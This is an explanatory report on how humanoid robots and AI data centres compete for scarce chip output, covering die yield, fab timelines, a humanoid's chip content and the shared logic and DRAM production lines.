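# Robot fleets and AI accelerators: competition for scarce chip output

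## Background: how chips are made and why robots need them

Robots and AI data centres both need semiconductor chips, some of which come from the same factories. A data centre holds thousands of AI accelerators, large chips such as Nvidia's B300 that train and run AI models. A robot carries a robot processor, a chip such as Nvidia's Jetson Thor or Tesla's AI5 that runs the robot's AI model, which turns camera images into movements. It also needs memory, sensors and power electronics, the chips that switch and convert the current for its motors. Only tens of thousands of humanoid robots are sold each year, too few to affect anyone's chip supply much. But Tesla is starting up a production line meant to make a million a year, and the makers of AI accelerators already want more manufacturing capacity than they can get. Some researchers expect robots to build chip factories one day. If they do,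 how companies divide chips between robots and data centres will affect how fast both can grow.

### From wafer to circuit board

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across and less than a millimetre thick. Machines lay a thin film on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive layer, project a pattern onto that layer and etch the pattern into the film. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times, first to form the transistors and then to wire them together in layers of metal. Making an advanced processor takes more than a thousand steps and three months or more. Because fabs make all their chips on wafers, the industry measures their capacity in wafers per month.

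At the end the wafer carries a grid of identical circuits, and a saw cuts it into dies, one for each chip. How many dies a wafer gives depends on their size. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies is

N ≈ πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A the area of one die. The second term removes the incomplete dies at the round edge. Some of the whole dies then fail because a speck of dust or a flaw in the pattern has ruined them, and a large die is more likely to catch a flaw. In the simplest model the working share is e^(−AD), where D is the number of defects per unit of area. The figures below assume 0.1 defects per square centimetre, an illustrative value.

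| Die area | Whole dies per 300 mm wafer | Working dies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mm² | 640 | 579 |
| 200 mm² | 306 | 251 |
| 800 mm² | 65 | 29 |

The dies in AI accelerators are about 800 mm², close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A wafer that yields 29 flawless dies of that size would yield about 250 of a quarter the area, nearly nine times as many. In practice, makers salvage some flawed large dies by switching off the damaged part, so the real gap is narrower. A robot processor with a small die therefore takes much less wafer capacity from data centres than an accelerator does.

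Packaging seals the fragile bare die and mounts it on a small base that carries power and signals. AI accelerators need a more complex form, called advanced packaging, which joins several dies and stacks of memory into one unit. The main process is CoWoS, from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors. Packaging has its own buildings, machines and waiting lists, so a company can have enough finished dies and still be short of finished chips. Finally, an assembler solders the packaged chip to a circuit board beside its memory and voltage regulators, and the board goes into a server rack or a robot's torso.

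### Logic, memory and power chips

Logic chips do the computing. Smaller transistors use less energy and more of them fit on a die, so makers of logic chips have spent decades shrinking them. Each generation of the manufacturing process is called a node. The newest, or leading-edge, nodes are TSMC's N4, N3 and N2 and their rivals at Samsung and Intel. They rely on lithography machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. Mature nodes are older and cheaper, and often run on equipment that the fab paid off years ago. Most microcontrollers (the small chips that run a single joint or sensor) are made on mature nodes.

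Memory chips and logic chips are made in separate fabs. DRAM, the working memory of nearly every computer, stores each bit as a charge in a microscopic capacitor, and making billions of these capacitors takes a different process from making logic. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron produce most of the world's DRAM. They sell it in several forms, including HBM, stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI accelerator, and LPDDR, low-power memory for phones, cars and robots.

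Power chips control electric current rather than process information. They have to withstand high voltages and shed heat, so shrinking them brings little benefit and mature nodes suit them well. Some makers use silicon carbide or gallium nitride instead of silicon, often on wafers smaller than 300 mm.

A fab cannot switch freely between these products. A line for power chips lacks the equipment to print an N3 processor, and a DRAM fab would have to replace many of its machines before it could make logic. Robots and data centres both need all three kinds of chip, but they compete for output only where their chips are made on the same kind of line.

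### Why chip output cannot rise quickly

A new fab needs a clean room the size of several football pitches, with filtered air, very pure water and foundations that damp vibration. The owner then has to order and install hundreds of machines, some of which take more than a year to arrive, and adjust the process until enough of the dies work. TSMC began building its first fab in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

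The newer Terafab project, a chip plant that Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX are building in Texas, has a similar timetable, even by its owners' account. MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* reports that Elon Musk, who runs both companies, told Tesla's shareholders on 3 December 2026 that early construction had started. 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on the same meeting, gives the end of 2028 as the target for volume production. The newspaper Nikkei, as relayed in Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Slips Overnight As Cybertruck Makes Way For Cybercab*, put the full-scale goal at a million wafers a month from 2032, of which 700,000 would be memory and 300,000 logic. If nothing slips, volume production would begin two years after the meeting and reach the planned scale after about six.

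Existing fabs can raise their output modestly within a year by adding machines in empty clean-room space or increasing the share of dies that work. Chipmakers hesitate to build new fabs in response to a boom in demand, because a fab costs tens of billions of dollars and loses money when idle.

Robot factories are much quicker to build than chip fabs. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, estimate that a company with unlimited money could build one in China in six to nine months. A new plant in most Western countries takes two years or more, though converting an American car plant can take six to ten months. Even the parts they consider scarcest, the precision gearboxes in a robot's joints, need tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and can be made without a clean room. So if demand for robots jumped,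 assembly lines could multiply well before any new fab opened, and robot makers would have to bid for wafers from existing fabs for the first few years.

### The fab-building loop

Robots might eventually ease the shortage by building and running fabs. In this fab-building loop, the fabs' chips go into more robots, which build further fabs, and into data centres, which run the AI that directs the robots.

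This idea is a special case of a broader one. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, describes robot factories that build more robot factories. Forethought expects this growth to feed back into AI by increasing the supply of energy and computing power. It also estimates the doubling time, or how long the number of robots takes to double. Each year, American manufacturing produces output worth about half as much as the buildings and machines it uses, so if all of that output went into new buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this by a factor of two to four, and after some further adjustments Forethought settles on about a year or less. Forethought calls the note rough, and its method is especially weak for chips because it treats all manufacturing capital as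 one pool, as if a dollar of new output could become a warehouse or a working fab equally fast.

No such loop exists yet. According to Denain and Rivière, most humanoids on sale cannot do much useful work, and buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière leave robots that build robots out of their projections because they expect the effect to start only once many capable machines are already at work.

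If the loop does start, someone has to decide at its last step how to divide the chips between robots and data centres. The two compete only for chips made on shared production lines, so a microcontroller in a robot's wrist takes nothing from a data centre. At Terafab, the choice will arise within a single plant. Tesla Mag's *Optimus*, a French fan site's dossier, cites SpaceX's plan for the plant to make processors for robots and driverless cars as well as high-power chips for computing. Accelerators add to the supply of AI as soon as they are in their racks, while robot processors add to it only after the robots have helped to finish a fab, perhaps years later, though that fab can then produce wafers for a long time. Whether robot demand slows the loop or speeds it up depends on how many wafers the robots take and how much sooner they get fabs running.

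### How many robots there are

"Robot" covers many machines besides humanoids. Denain and Rivière estimated world output in 2025 for five kinds:

| Kind of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |
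| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |

Humanoids are by far the rarest, but they make the best working case for a question about chips and fabs. As Forethought points out, people designed most of today's equipment for human workers, so the first robots to take over general physical labour may well be human-shaped. Humanoids also need a lot of onboard computing because they have to balance, see and handle unfamiliar objects, while a vacuum cleaner can navigate with a cheap chip and a welding arm mostly repeats a programmed path. The largest robot factories that companies have announced are also for humanoids. Humanoids may not always be the best case, since Forethought expects more specialised shapes to replace them eventually. An arm on a wheeled base, for example, might do much of the work in a fab with fewer motors and the same kind of processor.

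The six-month doubling time deserves some suspicion. Denain and Rivière themselves call the trend anomalous, because it starts from a few hundred machines and depends on buyers who do not yet use the robots productively. But it has continued into 2026. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, 432% more than a year earlier, according to 聯合新聞網's *IDC上半年全球人形機器人出貨量近2.5萬台*. That growth rate implies about 4,700 in the first half of 2025. Subtracting those from Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 leaves roughly 11,300 for the second half, so shipments slightly more than doubled from each half-year to the next. This is only a loose check, because the two counts may not use the same definitions.

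Other firms' counts for the same six months differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese vendors. 世界新聞網's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%* reports a count of 36,000 from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan. Frost & Sullivan probably includes many smaller, cheaper machines, which may explain part of the spread. Its revenue figure of $540 million works out at about $15,000 a robot, while IDC's market figure of over $740 million works out at about $30,000. Even the lowest count for the half-year exceeds the Epoch AI estimate for the whole of 2025. Nearly four fifths of IDC's total came from China.

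Tesla hopes to change these proportions with its humanoid, Optimus. In July 2026 it still listed the Optimus line at its factory in Fremont, California, as under construction, and noted that installed capacity is not the current production rate. On 21 October it announced that production had begun there, on what it calls its high-volume lines. The design capacity is a million robots a year, more than the 750,000 or so humanoids that IDC expects the whole world to ship in 2030. Musk said that Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of the line. He also said that it would probably take "a year, maybe longer" to reach the design capacity (Owens 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*).

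Tesla's October update said the Optimus production line was at an early stage of increasing production but didn't say how many robots it had built, according to the news site Infobae. The German investors' article *Tesla Aktie* found on 3 December that the company had still not published a number. At that day's shareholder meeting, Musk said he expected a useful robot, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* describes a plan to have 10,000 to 20,000 of the early robots practise tasks and collect training data instead of going to customers. Tesla also plans to give Optimus a new processor, the AI5, and 凤凰网 reports that volume production of that chip should begin only in the second quarter of 2027.

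## The chips inside a robot

A humanoid contains hundreds of chips, and most of them do simple jobs such as measuring an angle or switching a current. A research robot that Nvidia (2026) announced in June is a good example because Nvidia published its main parts as a reference design for other developers. It combines the body of a Chinese humanoid, the Unitree H2 Plus, with five-fingered hands from Sharpa and a Jetson Thor computer. It is nearly six feet (1.8 m) tall and weighs about 150 pounds (68 kg), according to eWeek's *Nvidia, Unitree, and Sharpa Launch New Humanoid Robot for Physical AI Research*. The body has 31 degrees of freedom, or independent directions of movement, and each hand has 22, for a total of 75. The counts below assume that each degree of freedom is a joint with its own motor, although some robot hands use one motor to move several finger segments.

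### The processor and its memory

Jetson Thor is a module, a circuit board of 100 by 87 mm that robot makers buy with memory included. Its main chip, the robot processor, combines an ordinary 14-core processor with a graphics processor that runs the robot's AI model. The graphics processor uses Nvidia's Blackwell design, as do the company's B300 accelerators. Nvidia's datasheet lists 128 GB of LPDDR5X memory for the larger version, the T5000, and a power draw that the robot maker can set between 40 and 130 W. The smaller T4000 has 64 GB and draws 40 to 70 W.

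Nvidia advertises the T5000's speed as 2,070 teraflops, or about two quadrillion calculations a second. The module reaches this speed only with coarse, four-bit numbers, and only in models with many zeros that the chip can skip. Nvidia also claims that it has 7.5 times the AI performance of the previous module, Orin. The heise online article *Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor costs 3499 US dollars as a dev kit* points out that the ratio is so high only because the T5000's figure is for four-bit numbers and Orin's is for eight-bit ones.

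Memory limits a robot's AI model as much as processing speed does, because the whole model has to fit in memory and the processor has to keep reading it from there. In July 2026 Nvidia announced two smaller Thor modules, the T3000 and T2000, for release in the first quarter of 2027. The last column of this table converts the memory of all four modules into DRAM dies, assuming each die holds 16 gigabits (2 GB), a common size.

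| Module | Peak speed, four-bit (teraflops) | LPDDR5X memory | DRAM dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5000 | 2,070 | 128 GB | 64 |
| T4000 | 1,200 | 64 GB | 32 |
| T3000 | 865 | 32 GB | 16 |
| T2000 | 400 | 16 GB | 8 |

Nvidia claims that the T3000 runs typical robot models about as fast as the T5000, and recommends it partly as a way to save money "amid high memory prices". The claim is plausible for models that fit into 32 GB, since both modules read their memory at 273 GB a second. The humanoid makers UBTech and Agile Robots have already cut their software's memory use by up to 15 GB, which let them replace the 64 GB version of Orin with the 32 GB one. A humanoid's DRAM needs therefore depend partly on DRAM prices, and switching from the T5000 to the T3000 would cut those needs by three quarters.

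DRAM loses its contents when the power goes off, so a robot also needs flash storage for its software, its model and any recordings. The Thor module has connections for a flash drive, which the robot maker adds. Nvidia's developer kit for a closely related module, the IGX T5000, comes with a 1 TB drive. If each flash die holds one terabit, the drive contains eight dies and a controller chip. Manufacturers make flash in dedicated fabs, where they stack memory cells in hundreds of layers.

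### Which node makes Jetson Thor

Reports differ on whether TSMC makes Thor's main chip on N4 or on a 3 nm process, and Nvidia's datasheet does not name the node. The evidence for N4 is better. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 10-Year Boom from Humanoids* cites a 2025 article in the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, whose supply-chain sources thought a 4 nm process likely. According to TrendForce, Commercial Times had earlier reported that Nvidia planned to move Thor to 4 nm, but this adds little because it comes from the same newspaper. Chip analysts at TechInsights have taken a T5000 apart, but the public summary of their *NVIDIA Jetson T5000 Module (P3834) Deep Dive Teardown* (2025) leaves out the node.

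The 3 nm figure may come from confusion with the GB10, the chip in Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computer. Like Thor, the GB10 combines Arm processor cores with a Blackwell graphics processor, and TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Floorplan Analysis* (2026) identifies it as a TSMC 3 nm product. Thor's node can't be inferred from the Blackwell name, because Nvidia's data-centre Blackwell chips use a 4 nm process and the GB10 uses 3 nm. N4 is the best available answer, but Nvidia has not confirmed it. Both are leading-edge TSMC nodes, so either way Thor needs the kind of production line that makes AI chips.

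The size of Thor's die is also uncertain. When Nvidia first presented Thor in 2022, it said the chip would have 77 billion transistors, only 3 billion fewer than its GH100 accelerator, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Drops DRIVE Atlan SoC, Introduces 2 PFLOPS DRIVE Thor*. The GH100's die measures 814 mm², so Thor's would measure about 780 mm² if its transistors were packed equally densely. But Nvidia may have shrunk the design since then. In 2022 it promised 2,000 teraflops with eight-bit numbers, whereas the T5000 reaches that speed only with four-bit numbers, which Blackwell chips process about twice as fast.

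TrendForce's 2025 article lists TSMC's N3P, a version of N3, as the manufacturing process for Tesla's AI5, the processor planned for Optimus. It also mentions rumours that Samsung might make 2 nm chips for Optimus at its new American factory.

### Cameras and motion sensors

The reference humanoid has a stereo camera in its head, which contains two image sensors side by side. The robot processor looks for the same point in both images and calculates its distance Z from the shift d between them:

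Z = fB/d

Here f is the focal length of the lenses and B is the distance between them. With one more camera on each wrist, the robot has four image sensors. According to its datasheet, Jetson Thor supports six cameras on direct connections and up to 20 through a network adapter.

Other robots measure depth with a time-of-flight sensor, which sends out infrared light and times its return. Light takes about 6.7 billionths of a second to travel to an object one metre away and back. Image sensors and time-of-flight sensors come from specialised production lines because their pixels have to collect light as well as pass on a signal. Many modern image sensors are made from two bonded wafers, one with the pixels and one with mature-node logic.

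A motion sensor helps the robot keep its balance. It measures how fast the body is tilting or accelerating by tracking the movement of microscopic silicon weights on springs. *Humanoid robots*, an article by STMicroelectronics, one of the main makers of these sensors, describes versions with a small machine-learning circuit inside. The circuit uses only milliwatts and can recognise a stumble within microseconds, before the data reach the robot processor.

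Sensors for force and touch are harder to get than cameras. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* counts them among the likely bottlenecks in humanoid production. According to McKinsey, the main constraint on the force sensors in wrists and ankles is the slow, precise calibration each one needs, so extra chip output would not remove the bottleneck.

### One joint, step by step

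Most of a humanoid's chips are in its joints. *Humanoid robotics* (Belančić, 2025), a presentation for the German chipmaker Infineon, lists the kinds of chip that control a joint motor. The robot processor might, for example, send a target of 90° to an elbow bent at 88°.

1. A small magnet turns with the shaft. The encoder, a magnetic sensor opposite the magnet, measures the direction of its field and sends the angle, 88°, to the joint's microcontroller.
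2. Current sensors measure the current in the motor's windings. The motor's torque, or turning force, is roughly proportional to this current.
3. The microcontroller compares 88° with 90°, calculates how much torque would close the gap smoothly and converts the result into a voltage for each of the motor's three windings.
4. A gate driver amplifies the microcontroller's signals, which are too weak to switch large transistors quickly. It also keeps the two transistors of a pair from conducting at the same time, which would short-circuit the battery.
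5. Six power transistors, two for each winding, connect the windings to the positive or the negative side of the battery. Current flows, the elbow moves and the encoder takes its next reading.

This cycle often repeats more than a thousand times a second. The transistors can only be on or off, so the microcontroller sets the voltage by timing them. If a winding is connected to the positive side for a share D of the time, its average voltage is

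V = D × V_battery

With a 48 V battery and D = 0.25, for example, the average is 12 V.

The main attraction of gallium nitride (GaN) transistors is that they switch faster, which gives a smoother current. In a test that Belančić presents, a motor drive with GaN transistors switched first 20,000 and then 100,000 times a second. The faster setting raised the efficiency of the whole system from 89% to 96% and lowered the motor's temperature from 68 to 55°C. Infineon, which sells these transistors, ran the test at the load of a hovering drone, so the gain in a robot's joint may be different. Infineon's managers told All About Industries that ordinary silicon remains better value in many joints and that the most heavily loaded joints will move to GaN more slowly.

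The choice of gearbox also affects the power chips. According to *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026), Unitree uses simple gearboxes that multiply the motor's torque by less than 20, whereas the precision gearboxes in many other robots multiply it by 30 to 200. Unitree's gearboxes can be up to 80% cheaper, but the motor has to supply more of the torque and may draw more current. Heat in the windings grows with the square of the current, which is why early Unitree humanoids overheated after holding a box for two or three minutes. The transistors carry the same current, so cheaper gearboxes may require larger power chips.

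### From one joint to the whole body

A typical joint needs about 13 chips: an encoder, two current sensors (the third winding's current follows from the other two), a microcontroller, a gate driver, six power transistors, a transceiver for the data link to the robot processor and a voltage regulator. This count is an assumption, since designs vary. Some makers add a second encoder behind the gearbox, and others buy chips that combine several of these functions.

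Finger joints can use fewer chips. STMicroelectronics describes a robotic hand in which one microcontroller runs five joints from a board that fits in the palm. Small finger motors can also use an integrated driver, a single chip that contains the six transistors and measures the current. With both designs combined, each joint needs only an encoder and an integrated driver, and every five joints share a microcontroller, a transceiver and a regulator. The lower figures in the last column are for hands of this kind, and the higher ones are for hands with 13 chips in every finger joint.

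| Robot | Joints in the body | Chips in body joints | Joints in both hands | Chips in all joints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's reference humanoid | 31 | 403 | 44 | 521–975 |
| Tesla Optimus | 28 | 364 | 50 | 494–1,014 |

The Optimus joint count comes from McKinsey. Without dexterous hands, both robots fall within McKinsey's general range of 20 to 40 main joint motors for humanoids. With hands, they slightly exceed Infineon's figure of up to 70. Dexterous hands more than double the number of motors but add only about 30 to 35% to the joint chips if the fingers share controllers.

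Suppliers rarely publish the process node of each chip in a robot's joints. Microcontrollers are usually made on 28 to 90 nm processes, while encoders and gate drivers are made on even older ones.

### Battery, radio and power supply

Lithium-ion cells can catch fire if they overcharge, so every battery pack needs chips to monitor it. A 48 V pack has about 13 cells in series at roughly 3.7 V each. Belančić lists a monitoring chip for up to 18 cells, so one is enough. It measures each cell's voltage and drains a little charge from the fuller cells to keep them even. The pack also needs a microcontroller, a current sensor, a transceiver, an authentication chip, and a driver with four transistors that can disconnect the pack, for a total of about ten chips.

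Voltage regulators convert the battery's 48 V into the lower voltages that the other chips need. The processor is the most demanding. A chip that uses 100 W at one volt draws 100 amperes, so several regulators have to share the load. A robot with one Thor module might have about 20 regulators outside its joints, though this too is an assumption.

One radio chip can handle both Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Nvidia's IGX kit has a separate Wi-Fi card and a safety microcontroller that can stop the robot if the main processor fails. According to McKinsey, most humanoid makers also combine a purchased AI computer with separate controllers, while Tesla handles the AI model, motion control and safety in one system adapted from its cars.

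### What the chips are worth

Two chipmakers have estimated the value of the chips in a humanoid robot. STMicroelectronics estimates around $600 of "addressable" content per robot, meaning chips of the kinds it could supply. This figure covers chips for sensing, control, motors, connectivity and power, which the company calls "everything below the brain". Infineon estimates an average of $500, also excluding the AI processor, and repeated the figure in a March press release (Infineon, 2026). Both companies sell these chips and gain if investors expect a large market. But the two competitors' estimates are close, and a moderate exaggeration would be small compared with the cost of the AI computer.

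All About Industries also reports that motor control is almost half of a robot's chip cost. This can only refer to the chips in Infineon's $500, since a Thor module alone costs far more. Half of $500 spread over 70 joints is about $3.60 a joint. A joint with 13 separate chips would be hard to build for that, so the estimate is probably for a robot with integrated drivers in its fingers.

Notebookcheck gives the T5000 Thor module's launch price as $2,999 each in quantities of 1,000. The other chips add $500 to $600, for a total of about $3,500 to $3,600, so the module makes up roughly 85% of the total. Its price includes the circuit board and Nvidia's profit, so it overstates what the silicon costs to make. Even so, most of the money goes to the module, which contains the leading-edge processor and the DRAM, while nearly all the other chips come from cheaper production lines.

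Using data from the market research firm Interact Analysis, Xiao (2026) estimates in *How Many Chips Does It Take to Build a Humanoid Robot?* that chips made up about 10% of a humanoid's parts cost in 2025. At that share, a robot with $35,500 of parts, near the bottom of McKinsey's range of $30,000 to $150,000, would contain $3,550 of chips. A T5000 is too expensive for cheap robots. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the parts cost of Unitree's G1 at $8,976, and a T5000 at list price would take up a third of that. Fleets of cheap humanoids would therefore need smaller processors with less memory, or would have to run their models elsewhere.

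Xiao expects the chips' share to reach 21.3% by 2031, mainly because more capable robots will need more silicon. But the share could also double to that level without any extra chips, if their cost stayed at $3,550 and the cost of the other parts fell from about $32,000 to $13,100. Humanoid makers hope for such a fall, and McKinsey cites a long-term target of less than $20,000 for all parts. Interact Analysis sells its forecasts to chipmakers, which gives it a reason to stress growth.

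Morgan Stanley forecasts that the total cost of a humanoid's parts will rise by about 15% between 2025 and 2030 and by a further 40% by 2045, because robots will need more computing power. Together, that is an increase of about 61%, whereas McKinsey considers a fall necessary for a mass market. *Morgan Stanley projects a humanoids chip TAM of $305B by 2045* (2025) reports that the bank expects annual sales of humanoid chips to reach $305 billion by then. That figure covers "key AI processors and sensors", so it includes the expensive computer that the two chipmakers leave out. It also depends on how many robots the bank expects, so it cannot confirm or refute an estimate per robot. The bank published the figure with a list of 25 companies for investors to follow, and it earns money when clients trade on such ideas.

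### Chips per robot

The table below applies these counts to Nvidia's reference humanoid with a T5000 module. The joint count, memory, storage, and head and wrist cameras come from published specifications. The number of chips per joint, the capacity of each memory die, and the counts of ten battery chips and 20 regulators are illustrative assumptions. Each chip is listed with the usual production process for its kind, except Thor, which is probably made on N4. The table counts each memory die separately because one sealed package can hold several.

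The total is about 510 chips without the hands and 630 to 1,090 with them. Xiao's estimate is higher, at 1,000 to 2,000, roughly ten times the number in a conventional industrial robot. Xiao does not say what counts as a chip, and the table omits small diodes and protection parts, which could account for much of the gap.

| Part | What it does | Number without hands | Number with hands | Usual production process |
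|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot processor | Runs the AI model | 1 | 1 | Leading-edge logic, probably N4 |
| DRAM (128 GB LPDDR5X) | Holds the model while it runs | 64 | 64 | DRAM fabs |
| Flash storage (1 TB) and controller | Keeps software and recordings | 9 | 9 | Flash fabs; logic line for the controller |
| Image sensors | Provide sight and depth | 4 | 4 | Specialised image-sensor lines |
| Motion sensor | Measures tilt and acceleration | 1 | 1 | Lines for micromechanical sensors |
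| Joint encoders | Measure joint angles | 31 | 75 | Mature node |
| Current sensors | Measure motor current | 62 | 62–150 | Mature node |
| Joint microcontrollers | Calculate the motor voltages | 31 | 41–75 | Mature node, 28–90 nm |
| Gate drivers or integrated drivers | Switch the transistors | 31 | 75 | Mature node |
| Power transistors | Feed the motors | 186 | 186–450 | Power-chip lines, silicon or GaN |
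| Joint transceivers and regulators | Carry data and supply power | 62 | 82–150 | Mature node |
| Safety microcontroller | Stops the robot after a fault | 1 | 1 | Mature node, 28–90 nm |
| Battery management | Monitors and protects the cells | 10 | 10 | Mature node and power-chip lines |
| Other voltage regulators | Supply the processor and sensors | 20 | 20 | Mature node and power-chip lines |
| Radio | Provides Wi-Fi and Bluetooth | 1 | 1 | Mostly mature node |
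| Total | | 514 | 632–1,086 | |

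## Production lines that robots and AI accelerators share

Robots compete with AI data centres on only some of the production lines in that table. Both need leading-edge logic, DRAM, flash and power chips, but data centres have little use for cameras or motion sensors. Advanced packaging, which limited the supply of AI accelerators a few years ago, probably matters only to data centres. A shared line causes little competition if it has spare capacity or its owner can expand it quickly. In late 2026, DRAM lines and TSMC's leading-edge nodes have no spare capacity and can't be expanded quickly.

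### Leading-edge logic

Nvidia's robot processors did not previously compete with its accelerators for production capacity. The chip in Orin, the previous Jetson module, was made on SF8, an older Samsung process. Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026) report in *Where Does a Robot Think*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that Thor moved to TSMC's N4, the node used for the Blackwell accelerators. This further supports N4 over conflicting reports that Thor uses a 3 nm process. Chiam and colleagues expect the next Jetson to use N3 and the one after that N2, alongside Nvidia's coming Rubin and Feynman accelerators. Nvidia has not announced such a plan, but newer nodes would suit battery-powered robots because they allow more calculations per watt.

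Chiam and colleagues also describe Thor's die as barely half the largest size a lithography machine can print, which would make it roughly 400 mm². The transistor count Nvidia gave in 2022 suggested about 780 mm². Using the formula and defect rate from the background section, a wafer yields about 96 working dies of 400 mm² but only 31 of 780 mm², so each robot would need two thirds less wafer capacity if the die is the smaller size. At 96 dies a wafer, a million robots would need about 10,400 wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimate about ten thousand for a million robot chips in 2030, which they consider negligible beside demand from data centres.

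In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from early 2026, Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, estimated that the chips for one gigawatt of Rubin accelerators would take about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 of 5 nm logic and 170,000 of DRAM. A gigawatt is the power draw of one very large data centre.

The pressure is greatest on N3, because Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all chose it for the accelerators they are introducing in 2026. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI takes just under 60% of N3 wafers in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. SemiAnalysis also expected TSMC to use more than 100% of its N3 capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC can exceed 100% because it sends some N3 wafers to other fabs for part of the processing.

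The 86% is a forecast for a single node. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of advanced logic output in 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines this output as TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers together, and the estimate excludes other companies' AI chips. The 12% doesn't contradict the 86%, but it is a reminder that phones and computers still took most leading-edge wafers in 2025.

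The supply of N4 wafers for Thor could rise or fall. Accelerators that move to N3 free N4 wafers for other chips. But N4 belongs to TSMC's 5 nm family, and TSMC is converting some of its 5 nm equipment to 3 nm production, according to 周 (2026) in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*. The 5 nm family's share of TSMC's revenue fell from 36% in the first quarter of 2026 to 28% in the third, while 3 nm's share rose from 25% to 33%.

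TSMC can do little about the shortage before 2028. In January its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that a fab takes two to three years to build, so this year's spending would add almost nothing in 2026 and only a little in 2027. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, which quotes him, gives the planned spending as $52–56 billion. By October TSMC's budget for the year was $60–64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the October investor conference, lists what the money should bring:

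- TSMC expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027.
- The second Arizona fab should begin volume production in the third quarter of 2027.
- Two more 3 nm fabs should start volume production in 2028, one in Tainan in the first half of the year and one in Japan.

At the same conference Wei still called the gap between supply and demand large, as UDN's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026) reports.

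A robot maker can also use a foundry other than TSMC. Patel points out that Musk signed a large contract with Samsung to make robot chips in Texas, where Nvidia is almost the only other customer for AI chips. This way, Tesla avoids bidding against accelerator designers for TSMC's wafers. However, Samsung's leading-edge processes have a weaker record than TSMC's, and moving a chip from one foundry to the other takes years.

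### DRAM and flash

Robots and data centres compete more directly for memory than for logic. Accelerators use HBM and robots use LPDDR, but S&P Global (2026) explains that HBM comes from the same production lines as standard DRAM. AI servers also contain LPDDR5X, the same type of memory as Jetson Thor. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) lists LPDDR5X among the products whose purchases for AI servers increased in the second quarter.

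HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. SemiAnalysis and *The DRAM Supply Gap That Years of Spending Cannot Close* (TechInsights, 2026) both give this ratio, and SemiAnalysis expects it to approach four with HBM4, the newest generation. HBM needs the extra area because part of each die goes to vertical connections and a very wide interface, and because one bad die can spoil a finished stack.

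Data centres accept this cost because HBM is so much faster. According to Patel, one HBM4 stack transfers 2,048 bits at a time, about ten billion times a second, which works out as

2,048 × 10 billion ÷ 8 ≈ 2,560 GB a second

Ordinary DDR5 memory provides 64 to 128 GB a second along the same length of the processor's edge. All the memory in a T5000 provides 273 GB a second.

Each wafer that a maker switches from conventional DRAM to HBM removes one wafer of conventional DRAM and yields a third as many bits as HBM. Creative Strategies' *Memory's $200B Inflection* misapplies this ratio when it claims that moving 100,000 to 120,000 wafers a month to HBM removes the equivalent of 300,000 to 350,000 wafers of conventional DRAM. The squeeze on LPDDR is real, but this calculation overstates it threefold.

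Public figures for world DRAM output are hard to find, so it has to be estimated. TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) relays a Commercial Times projection that cloud computing would use 3 exabytes (3 billion GB) of high-speed memory in 2026, taking up nearly 20% of the world's DRAM wafer capacity. If each bit of this memory takes three times the wafer area of ordinary DRAM, the same capacity could make 9 exabytes of ordinary DRAM. Since 9 is 20% of 45, all the world's lines together could make about 45 exabytes of ordinary DRAM a year. Their actual output is lower, at 45 − 9 + 3 = 39 exabytes, because some of them make HBM. If the area ratio were 2.5 instead of 3, the estimate would be 33 exabytes, and if it were 4, the estimate would be 51. The true average ratio may be below that of HBM alone, since the 3 exabytes include graphics memory.

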